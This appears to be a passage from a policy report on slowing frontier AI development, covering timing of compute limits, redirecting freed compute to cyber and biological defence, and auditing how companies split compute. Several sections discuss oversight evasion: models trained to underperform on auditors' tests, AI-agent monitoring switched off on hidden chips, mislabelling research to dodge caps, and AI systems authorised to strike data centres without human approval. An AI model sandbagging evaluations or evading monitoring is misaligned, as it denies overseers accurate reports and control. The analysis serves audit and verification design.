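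Forethought worries most that leaders would choose not to respond to a violation. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's reluctance to start a war that would destroy both, but here that reluctance would protect the country that cheated. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. China's compute would also fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth, because the protected reserves favour the United States. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

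Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the choice of locations by arguing that neither country could defend data centres next to its rival, so the owner would probably destroy them itself to keep the rival from seizing them. If the data centres were further away, the countries might fight over them or decide that destroying them wasn't worth it. This is a reasonable answer to the threat of seizure, but it doesn't help if inspectors notice cheating too late or if both leaders decide to race. The countries could well have to rely on this mechanism, since one of the plan's authors puts the chance of the deal breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years at about 50%. Getting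 the data centres built would also be difficult. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country.

The AI Futures Project considers such a deterrent less important for a slowdown within the United States, which could last only about a year before China caught up.

### Starting now or waiting for automated coding

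In August 2026, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time of the Automated Coder, but its members disagreed about whether to start immediately. Some thought an early start was clearly good, while others thought it would make little difference or help slightly. They all wanted to try moderate limits immediately so that governments and companies could learn how to run stricter ones.

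Starting the limits early delays the Automated Coder but gives companies more compute for the takeoff that follows. If total compute grows fourfold a year, companies would have four times as much after a one-year delay. That would make the takeoff about 2.6 times as fast, according to the estimate that Forethought uses. If the limits ended when the takeoff began, an 18-month takeoff would shrink to about seven months, erasing 11 of the 12 months gained from the delay. Early limits are therefore much more useful if they stay in force during the takeoff.

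Starting early could also use up the American lead over China. But if American companies have weak security, racing ahead mainly gives China better models to steal, and a slower pace would give the companies time to improve their defences. Waiting is also politically risky, because a government that plans to act later may change its mind, or officials may not agree that AI has automated coding until it has passed more dangerous milestones.

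By the end of the year, several of the project's members favoured acting immediately. Lifland wants pacing to begin as soon as possible, and Dean and Larsen propose a start in January 2027. Larsen and colleagues argue that safety methods, security and society's preparations are already inadequate. The members changed their view after shortening their forecasts. In August, their median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030, so waiting for it could have meant several years without limits. If it is only months away, acting now differs little from waiting. Someone who still expects it in 2030 has more reason to worry that early limits would let chips accumulate, use up political support and end before they were most needed.

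felipecalerof is unsure that a slowdown will ever be necessary and would rather prepare one that depends on evidence. A government could watch how much AI speeds up researchers, how much compute companies use for internal research and how fast general test scores rise. Limits could take effect automatically when these measures crossed a threshold, because officials may decide too slowly. But the measures are still uncertain. A threshold of 1.5 would already have triggered limits on METR's central estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but not on its lowest estimate.

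Weak limits introduced now might be easier to accept, and a government could tighten them if the evidence became more worrying. felipecalerof also gives the opposing argument that a government with the power to slow AI may use it even when another policy would work better.

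## Using the freed compute for defence and government

A slowdown gives people time to prepare for more capable AI and frees chips that could help them prepare. IFP would move part of the compute taken from research into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes. Stronger defences could also delay the need for a slowdown. For instance, Anthropic's Mythos model is so good at finding software flaws that the US government restricted its use. IFP argues that this restriction would have been unnecessary if companies and agencies had secure systems and could patch new flaws quickly.

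### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for developing some technologies faster than others, favouring those that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The approach rejects defences that work by giving a central authority more power. Buterin connects the two aims because he thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects easy attack to lead to a period of conflict and then rule by the strongest.

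He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists sequence the virus's genome, a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months without a lockdown.

Buterin opposes slowing technology in general, because growth has done so much good and because whoever cheats most on a slowdown gets ahead. But AI safety researchers objected that superintelligence might be only six years away, too soon for such defences to be ready. He found this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay and suggested two responses. The milder one is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and takes over, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability seemed too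 weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could keep one running without keeping them all running. Buterin wants this because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. But the scheme would also stop chips used to search software for flaws or track a virus. Defenders would gain time but lose most of their computing power. Moving compute from research to defence avoids that loss, but someone then has to check what each chip is doing.

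Buterin regards both responses as stopgaps. He expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do today, so the defences have to be in place by then.

### Adapting to AI that attackers will have

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps: a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Pacing acts on the first step, while adaptation acts on the last three, once the capability exists. For example, if criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find, limit who can open sensitive files, and plant false documents among the real ones so that stolen data is less useful.

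Climate policy similarly distinguishes between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to preparation. They expect preparation for AI to become more important as restrictions on developers become less effective. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, but two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, and a cap on the largest companies does little to stop costs from falling like this.

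*Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends giving defenders the best models while attackers still have weaker ones. It calls this "differential access" and divides it into three levels. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk tools, manage who gets medium-risk ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default, while still putting defenders first.

Defenders may have only a short head start. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to match the new cyber models in slightly less than a year, if it has not done so already. IFP put the gap at about eight months, with AI's cyber capabilities doubling roughly every five months. On those figures, defenders with the newest model would have about three times the AI cyber capability of those eight months behind. A rule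 that slowed only the leading companies would shrink this advantage. Pacing therefore helps cyber defence most if defenders use the head start early or if the followers slow down too.

### Repairing and rewriting software

Defenders already use AI agents to search for software flaws on a large scale. The agents read a program's code, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them to confirm they are real. Microsoft's MDASH system uses teams of agents for this, and US agencies could begin to preview it in September, according to *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

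Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can fix their own software first. R Street's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* puts the number of participants at 200, before Anthropic paused the expansion because of a federal decision barring foreign nationals from the model. OpenAI gives a broader set of verified defenders access in tiers. In November, NATO staff built and ran AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). The White House has set up a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI finds (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

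The best public figures on results come from Anthropic's search for flaws in open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse this software, and much of the world's infrastructure depends on it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws found by its models (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94% of those reviewed were real.

IFP proposes a three-year national programme, Operation Patchlight, that would do this on a larger scale and give the defenders of critical infrastructure free compute. It also supports "The Great Refactor", in which AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of critical open-source code into Rust by 2030. Rust is a programming language that prevents most memory errors, such as writing data outside the space set aside for it. Anthropic's list includes more than 90 flaws with public entries in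 the main vulnerability catalogue, and about two-thirds of these are memory errors. The true proportion may be lower, since memory errors often crash a program, which makes them easy to confirm. Translation would also leave some gaps, because programmers can switch off Rust's checks in parts of a program, and at least one memory error on the list is in a Rust file.

Another flaw on the list let attackers forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The code's logic was wrong, and a faithful translation into Rust would have copied the mistake. A proof of correctness could prevent such errors. Programmers write a specification, which states in precise logical terms what the code must do. An AI then writes the code and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small program checks each step of the proof. People still have to check that the specification is right, but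 it is usually much shorter than the code, so proofs could save human reviewers time in a way that longer lists of flaws cannot.

### Detecting and countering biological threats

Compute has a smaller role in biological defence, because defenders mostly lack factories, equipment and stockpiles. AI can supply the information and practical know-how that attackers mostly lack, and IFP concludes that it will probably speed up attackers more than defenders. Whether AI helps beginners make weapons is still disputed. The measured effect was not significant in mid-2025, but models have kept improving on every biology benchmark since then.

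Disease detection makes the most use of chips. IFP wants the US government to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that sequences all the genetic material in samples from travellers, hospitals and wastewater. The system could therefore detect new diseases as well as known ones. AI tools would search billions of data points for unusual patterns. Companies that make DNA to order could also use compute to screen their customers and orders.

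Most of IFP's other proposals need physical work. The government would stockpile respirators and medicines, keep factories ready to produce new ones, and test ways of cleaning indoor air with ultraviolet light or glycol vapour. More chips might improve the designs, but people would still have to stock the warehouses and install the lamps.

### Public administration

Governments could use more compute to measure what AI can do. IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US testing centre CAISI and has previously recommended a staff of 184. Some CAISI staff would work inside AI companies. The National Security Agency would report how well models perform in real codebreaking and hacking operations, which would show whether test scores reflect practical ability. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes further and calls for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological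 weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency or licensed private testers would run the tests, and the government could block a model that failed.

Auditors could use AI too. IFP describes an AI inspector that would read a company's confidential records, answer a narrow question such as whether the company broke an agreement, and then lose its memory of what it had read. It could examine far more records than human auditors if both the company and the government trusted it.

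Forecasting would help agencies decide what to prepare for. Buterin suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices give a running estimate of the odds. AI models could take part and make many more forecasts than people can. Amodei wants governments to track job losses using data they hold and AI companies don't, such as tax and employment records. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with the shocks that forecasters expect. Officials would define the outcome they care about, identify the capacities likely to affect it, and choose ways to measure them.

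Ordinary administration, such as drug regulation, might benefit from more compute. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation in the United States or Europe, and Amodei expects AI to produce so many candidates that the system will become backlogged. With more compute, regulators could check applications faster and use simulations to predict toxicity or choose doses. But they would first have to decide when a simulation can replace an experiment, which more compute wouldn't resolve.

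### Who would allocate the compute

A rule that reserves compute for customers would already cover many of these uses, since hospitals and government agencies that pay to run a model are customers. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggested a simpler version, with 80% of compute for customers and 20% for research, along with more AI expertise in government. Neither version guarantees compute to defenders who can't pay, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

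Requiring companies to use a share of their freed compute for defence would support defence projects without new public spending. However, the companies would choose the projects and might prefer ones that bring good publicity or future customers. Regulators would also have to define what counts as defence, which raises the same problem as defining safety research.

If the state bought the compute, it could choose the projects itself. IFP wants CAISI to sign contracts with AI companies, for example to subsidise the compute of their alignment teams, who work on making models behave as intended. The state's budget would limit how much compute it could buy. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that the US Army worries about the cost of running AI agents even to defend its own networks. The agents in its Project Griffin would monitor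 network sensors and respond to attacks automatically, so they could use a lot of compute every day.

Companies can also donate compute to nonprofits, but someone has to choose the recipients. Buterin notes that popular votes tend to overlook obscure software that many other programs depend on. Under his "deep funding" scheme, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. Competing AI models extend these answers to the whole network of projects, and the models whose answers best match the jurors' get the most weight. Buterin designed the scheme to distribute money, but it could also divide donated compute.

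A public computing centre would give the government control of the chips as well. IFP cites estimates by the research organisation RAND that a secure centre that could run sensitive models would cost $37 million to $50 million for a pilot and $277 million to $345 million for a full version. IFP also suggests that towns could ask for compute for local universities in return for hosting a data centre.

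Current access programmes leave many defenders out. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue for a federal programme because the companies' own schemes are too limited. Other countries have fewer options. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found that Britain had received Mythos and the European Union had been offered access, while most governments had nothing.

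### What 5% of a large developer's compute could do

Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, so a 5% share would be worth $2.5 billion a year. The following budget would use half of it.

| Use | Compute per year | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and patching all 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list | $250 million | About $6,600 for each flaw |
| Rewriting 500 million lines of critical code | $1 billion | $2 for each line |
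| Left over | $1.25 billion | About 15 times the yearly budget IFP proposes for CAISI |

The figure of 500 million lines is one reading of IFP's "hundreds of millions". If running a model costs $25 per million tokens, which is also an assumption, $2 buys 80,000 tokens. A line of code is about ten tokens long. Agents use many more tokens than end up in the final code, because they read the surrounding program, run tests and discard failed attempts, but 80,000 tokens would leave plenty of room for that.

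For these two projects, a shortage of compute would probably stop being the main obstacle well before the 5% ran out. But the share would be chip time, not money, so it couldn't pay the people who review the results. CAISI would still need funding for the salaries of its 184 staff.

### When people are the bottleneck

Anthropic's figures show how quickly human work becomes the limit. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers of the affected software, who had patched 629. In May, a message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026), a computer security project, gave the totals as 1,596 reported and 97 patched. Between those dates, the proportion patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled to about 4,460. At the average pace over that period, about three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic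 reported no more flaws.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because patches take time and many of the reports were recent. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), also found the low patch rate strange and objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic because it would not release details. But Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down so they have time to design fixes. If companies used freed compute only to find more flaws, the queue would get longer.

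Spending the compute on writing and testing patches would make more sense. Maintainers would still have to review the patches, and every organisation that uses the software would then have to install them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, because finding a flaw and building an attack are easy to automate, whereas defenders have to monitor systems, check alerts and coordinate repairs across large organisations. It says defenders could gain the advantage in the longer term, because they can see the inside of their own systems and could check and repair them continuously.

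Organisations that are slow to update their systems are most at risk. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that an attacker needs little more than a laptop, and that AI removes the shortage of skilled people that used to limit the number of attacks. *The dual use gap* adds that a small business or local government has old equipment, abandoned software and few staff, so each defence has to fit a different set of problems. Giving such an organisation a powerful model does little if nobody there has time to use it. Lawfare makes this criticism of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, neither of which has a concrete plan for turning access into working defences.

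Institutions can be slow to act even when the remedy is known. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend funding both AI for defence and organisations that can carry out the work. IFP considers CAISI's independence and its access to senior officials more important than its size. A government that gave such an agency compute but no authority would get better measurements but might not act on them.

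### When defence helps attackers

Searching for flaws takes the same skills whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Even a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to attackers, so Anthropic at first publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw but lets outsiders check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the record. Governments may also want to use these skills for attack. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the US government was preparing to enlist companies in operations against foreign cybercriminals. Compute set aside for defence could easily be used for such operations unless the rules excluded them.

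Defensive agents can also become targets. An Army official quoted by Lawrence warned that a network would be more exposed than before if an adversary could attack the agents protecting it.

The effect of defensive work on pacing depends on whether defenders train new models or only run existing ones. Running a finished model to patch hospital software adds little to AI capabilities. Training a model to find subtler flaws or write harder proofs might make it better at programming and reasoning in general, including AI research. Dean and Larsen would count that training as capabilities research. Regulators could therefore allow defenders unlimited inference while keeping defensive training under the research cap. This would delay some useful tools but close an obvious loophole in the cap.

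Biology needs a similar distinction. Air filters and respirators are of almost no use to an attacker, but models that can design viruses to help test vaccines could also help someone make a weapon. Buterin's approach favours tools that are naturally better for protection than for attack. In biology, many of these are physical objects that need little compute.

### When the government is the danger

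More compute would also make a government better at controlling its own people. A public computing centre that searches wastewater data for new viruses could use the same chips to search citizens' messages. Amodei warns that AI could infer the most private details of every citizen's life from data that is already widely available, and that automated drones might carry out unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. He wants autonomous weapons to remain subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

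Buterin insists on decentralisation partly because of this danger. He argues that central authorities often create the risks they are supposed to manage, or manage them badly. His examples include the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. On this view, a government should help many independent defenders instead of collecting the freed compute in one agency.

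How a government gets its compute affects how easily it could abuse that compute. If it rents a company's models, the company can keep records and refuse some uses, although a government that also regulates the company could press it to cooperate. A government with its own data centre can run models in secret. That secrecy has legitimate uses, such as protecting a dangerous model from theft, so banning government data centres would have drawbacks too. Lawmakers could instead give some of the compute to courts, legislatures and independent auditors, who would then be better able to watch the agencies that hold the rest.

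## Checking how a company uses its compute

A limit on research compute can work only if someone outside the company knows how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen propose that each frontier company regularly report how it divides its compute, and that an independent auditor check the report. They call this verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD. VCAD would let a company prove that it was slowing down, though it would not slow AI development by itself. A later law could also rely on a procedure that companies had already practised.

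### From a log of jobs to a published split

The company first builds a single database of every job its chips run. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time, the number of chip-hours and the person or account responsible. Research entries also list the code and datasets, while inference entries list the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is used for training. Because AI agents can start research jobs, the database links each job to the agent that launched it and to any further jobs that job launched. An auditor can then trace a chain of experiments back to its origin.

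The log is incomplete because some customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their conversations. An auditor can see how many tokens these customers used, but not what they used them for.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It then separates the jobs that improve capabilities from the rest and estimates how much compute sat idle.

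A hypothetical company shows how these steps fit together. It has 200,000 older chips, each equal to one H100, and 100,000 newer chips, each equal to three, so its total is 500,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives the chips' average use over two weeks.

| Use | Older chips | Newer chips | H100-equivalents | Share reported | Share after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 0 | 80,000 | 240,000 | 48% | 52% |
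| Customer use that feeds into training | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Other customer use | 140,000 | 10,000 | 170,000 | 34% | 34% |
| Misuse classifiers | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 4% | 4% |
| Other research | 10,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 5% | 4% |
| Idle | 20,000 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 7% | 4% |

Counting chips without converting them to H100 equivalents would put capabilities research at 27%, because the company runs all of that research on newer chips. Converting them raises the share to 48%. If the company counted a newer chip as only two H100s, the share would fall to 40% with no change in the work. No single ratio is exactly right, since a newer chip may be three times as fast at training but only twice as fast at inference. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their ratios.

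California's SB 27, which would cap research compute from April 2027, has looser rules for measuring it. Lifland and colleagues object that the bill lets each developer choose how to measure its operations. A developer with many kinds of chip could choose a method, and assign chips to jobs, to make its research share look as small as possible.

The invented company also trained on some of its customers' conversations. Counting the compute used for those conversations as capabilities brings the reported total to 50%. The auditor then finds two errors. The company listed a project that used 1% of its compute under other research, but the project also produced a better training method. It also listed the 5,000 newer chips as idle when they had run experiments, which adds 3%. The true total is 54%, so the company would have broken a 50% cap that it seemed to meet.

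Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a split like this about every two weeks. The company would also explain its method, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would publish the random sample of about 30 projects classed as not improving capabilities as well.

Splitting a mislabelled project into small pieces wouldn't keep it out of this sample. If mislabelled work uses a fifth of the compute in that category, at least one piece will almost certainly appear among 30 draws, however many pieces there are. Frequent reports also help catch smaller projects. A project that uses 1% of the category's compute has a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, but more than a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once in a year of reports. The check still depends on the project descriptions, and a vague one could make capabilities work sound harmless.

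Companies may resist publishing these figures. A compute split published every fortnight could show rivals when a company had begun a big research push, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, because auditors could verify a limit without it. Competitors and the public would then have to trust the auditors. Dean and Larsen want the figures published partly because they hope one company's visible restraint will push others to match it.

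### What counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, to include experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training better models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. They admit they can't draw a precise boundary, but think its exact position matters little as long as a company can't get large gains in capability from compute it has classed as something else.

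An auditor who sees only the code can't always tell whether a team is doing capabilities research, because that sometimes depends on how the team uses its software and results. A team that filters out low-quality training data is doing capabilities work, but another team might use the same software to remove instructions for making nerve gas, which doesn't make the model more capable at anything useful. Testing a model for dangerous skills doesn't improve it either, but the test becomes part of capabilities research if researchers use the scores to choose between training methods.

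The broad definition makes it harder for a company to pass off capabilities research as safety research, but it also discourages some useful safety work. A safety experiment that happens to improve capabilities would count against the cap, so it would compete for compute with ordinary attempts to build a better model, which the company has a commercial reason to prefer. A narrower definition would exempt such experiments but make it easier to relabel capabilities research as safety research.

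Auditors can partly check the classification by testing the company's internal models. If the models improve much faster than the reported research compute would suggest, auditors have reason to re-examine the classification, although an unexpected advance in algorithms could also explain the improvement. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden skill emerges, and by having AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that it trained models to underperform.

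### Visible compute and hidden compute

According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish that the company is using its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. To check the visible compute, the auditor could choose entries from the log, examine the code and output, and question the staff responsible. To find hidden compute, the auditor would have to look beyond the log, for instance at chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills. The large sums involved make this easier. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, hiding 5% would mean concealing about $500 million in payments every three months.

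Lifland argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips requires both findings, even if the rule never mentions compute. If large training runs need approval, a company could do an unapproved run on chips inspectors don't know about. If only older models may assist AI research, an auditor has to confirm that no internal job uses a newer one and that jobs labelled as customers' really come from customers. The auditor also has to check that nobody outside the company is using the new model for research and passing the results back. Even if companies must monitor their AI agents, one could turn the monitoring off on hidden chips.

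Final training runs can take up a small share of a company's compute, even though each frontier run is large. If research takes 60% of the compute and final runs take a tenth as much, all the final runs together use only 6%. An auditor who failed to account for 6% could, in principle, miss every one of them. Approving training runs may therefore need almost as much precision as enforcing a cap, although a run concentrated in one big cluster would be easier to find than the same compute scattered across thousands of experiments.

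### Misreporting and the 6% estimate

Dean and Larsen identify seven points where a disclosure could go wrong. The main kinds of misreporting are classing capabilities work as something else, using another company's compute without counting it, and leaving chips out of the log. The first two can happen without a plan to deceive. A team that wants more chips has a reason to describe its project as safety research, and its managers have little reason to object. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly that the company neither mislabels capabilities work nor omits outside compute, which would make it harder to do either by accident.

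Executives could also lie, or a group of employees could hide work from the executives. Dean and Larsen expect the disclosures to make leaders investigate their own companies more carefully, since a chief executive who has to publish a figure will want to be sure it is true.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is reliable enough to enforce a slowdown, because a company under a cap has much more to gain from cheating than one that only has to report. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even with this incentive to cheat. They base this estimate on their own analysis of possible attacks and countermeasures, not on a trial. They also say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

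An error of this size matters more under a strict cap than under a mild one. Suppose it means six percentage points of a company's total compute. A company that reported using 20% for capabilities could then be using 26%. With an exponent of 0.5 for research compute, the cut from 64% would slow software research by a factor of 1.6 instead of 1.8. A company that reported 5% could be using 11%, which would reduce the slowdown from a factor of 3.6 to 2.4. The AI Futures Project's 5% allowance for capabilities would therefore need more accurate auditing than Dean and Larsen expect to be possible, or a government would have to accept that the true limit was about twice the official one.

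### Auditors with employee-level access

How much an auditor can find depends on their level of access. At the lower levels listed by the AI Futures Project, auditors see only public information, or the company answers their questions and runs tests for them. At higher levels, they use the company's systems as an employee would, or work inside its offices. The group would give compute auditors roughly the access of a privileged employee, and thinks such auditors, backed by government enforcement, should be enough within one country. Devices that monitor data centres directly could go further, but David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy.

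Software could strengthen the audit sooner. Some chips have a protected area that can sign a statement about which program is running. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about its computing without revealing the data behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would struggle to defeat such tools without physically tampering with its own data centres, and it considers such tampering unlikely.

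Outside evaluators have gained much more access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

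A few days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may be less willing than a non-profit to offend a major AI developer.

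In October, six METR employees began working at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but the company can make them remove certain sensitive details (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

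METR's first results under this arrangement appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator with private data could therefore publish a finding that was awkward for the company it was reviewing. Anthropic could still remove material from the accompanying study of how fast AI was speeding up its research, but METR had the right to say when it had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was removed. Anthropic said it removed details that might help other developers move faster.

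A compute audit could avoid some of these disputes over redaction if the company and the auditor agreed beforehand which figures to publish. But METR's work so far doesn't show that such an audit is feasible, because estimating how much AI speeds up research is a different task from certifying that every job is labeled correctly and no chips are missing. Six people could check only a tiny fraction of the jobs at a company of Anthropic's size by hand, so a full audit would depend heavily on AI tools.

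### Whistleblowers and penalties

The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with employees and strong whistleblower protection might be enough to verify compute shares, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. Hiding a large research programme would take the cooperation of many engineers, any one of whom could reveal it. These methods work less well against gradual mislabelling, which may happen without any employee thinking the company is cheating. They will also become less effective as AI agents take over research, because fewer people will know what a given computing job was for.

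Dean and Larsen would look first to SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for penalties. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about whether they have done so. If a company's framework promised regular compute disclosures, a false one could break the law. However, SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on compute in 13 minutes. It also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might cover much of the unplanned misreporting that worries Dean and Larsen. Its special whistleblower protections apply to staff who assess or manage severe risks, so an engineer who keeps the log might have to rely on general employment law.

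Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move as soon as possible to a channel with stronger penalties, such as a company's financial reports. American executives who knowingly certify false financial reports for a listed company can go to prison.

SB 27 would separately require large developers to publish monthly accounts of how they divide compute between reducing risk, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue per violation per day. A million dollars is less than 1% of Anthropic's daily spending on compute, so the deterrent depends mostly on the percentage, which the bill leaves blank. Lifland and colleagues consider the enforcement too weak and too slow. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and there are no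 criminal penalties. Independent verification would begin in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not conduct its own audits in the meantime.

Another California bill, AB 1, could bring in auditors through the existing law, SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement, and expects it to pass in similar form. California also needs a way to decide who is qualified to audit. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the state has passed SB 813, which provides for certifying independent AI verifiers by 2028. She also reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, paid for. An audit that relied on AI to read millions of log entries could cost a similar amount every month.

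### Testing the audit before a cap

The AI Futures Project recommends testing these checks before any limit depends on them. Companies and the government could agree in advance on the auditors and their access, then practise measuring how much compute goes to serving customers. A trial would show whether different reviewers classify the same project in the same way, how much the audit costs, and how often the log doesn't match other records.

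A voluntary trial would probably make the audit look more accurate than it is, because a company has little reason to cheat when no cap applies. The trial could correct for this by borrowing a method from computer security, where companies pay people to attack their own systems. A team of employees could try to disguise capabilities research from the auditors and earn a reward for every job that got through. The share of disguised compute that the auditors missed would be the first direct evidence on whether 6% is realistic.

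## Checking compliance between rival states

When an auditor checks a company's compute disclosures, the government can order the company to open its records and prosecute executives who lie. Rival states have no higher authority with these powers over them, and a government may help its own companies cheat. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft written at MIRI, Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all its AI companies work together to break an agreement, with help from some of the world's best hackers.

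The inspecting country is a threat too, because it may want to steal the models, code and data it inspects. Neither side can therefore rely on electronics supplied by the other. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon. This adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic devices that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

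Inspectors have an advantage because a cheater has to stay hidden every time. They can deter cheating by checking a small random sample, as long as the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. But a country that valued a secret lead in AI more than it feared the penalty would cheat even if detection were certain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors have to do all four well, because a cheater will exploit whichever one they do worst. They must confirm that declared jobs produced the outputs the operator reported, that those jobs followed the rules, that nothing else ran in the known data centres, and that no secret data centres exist.

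### Finding the chips

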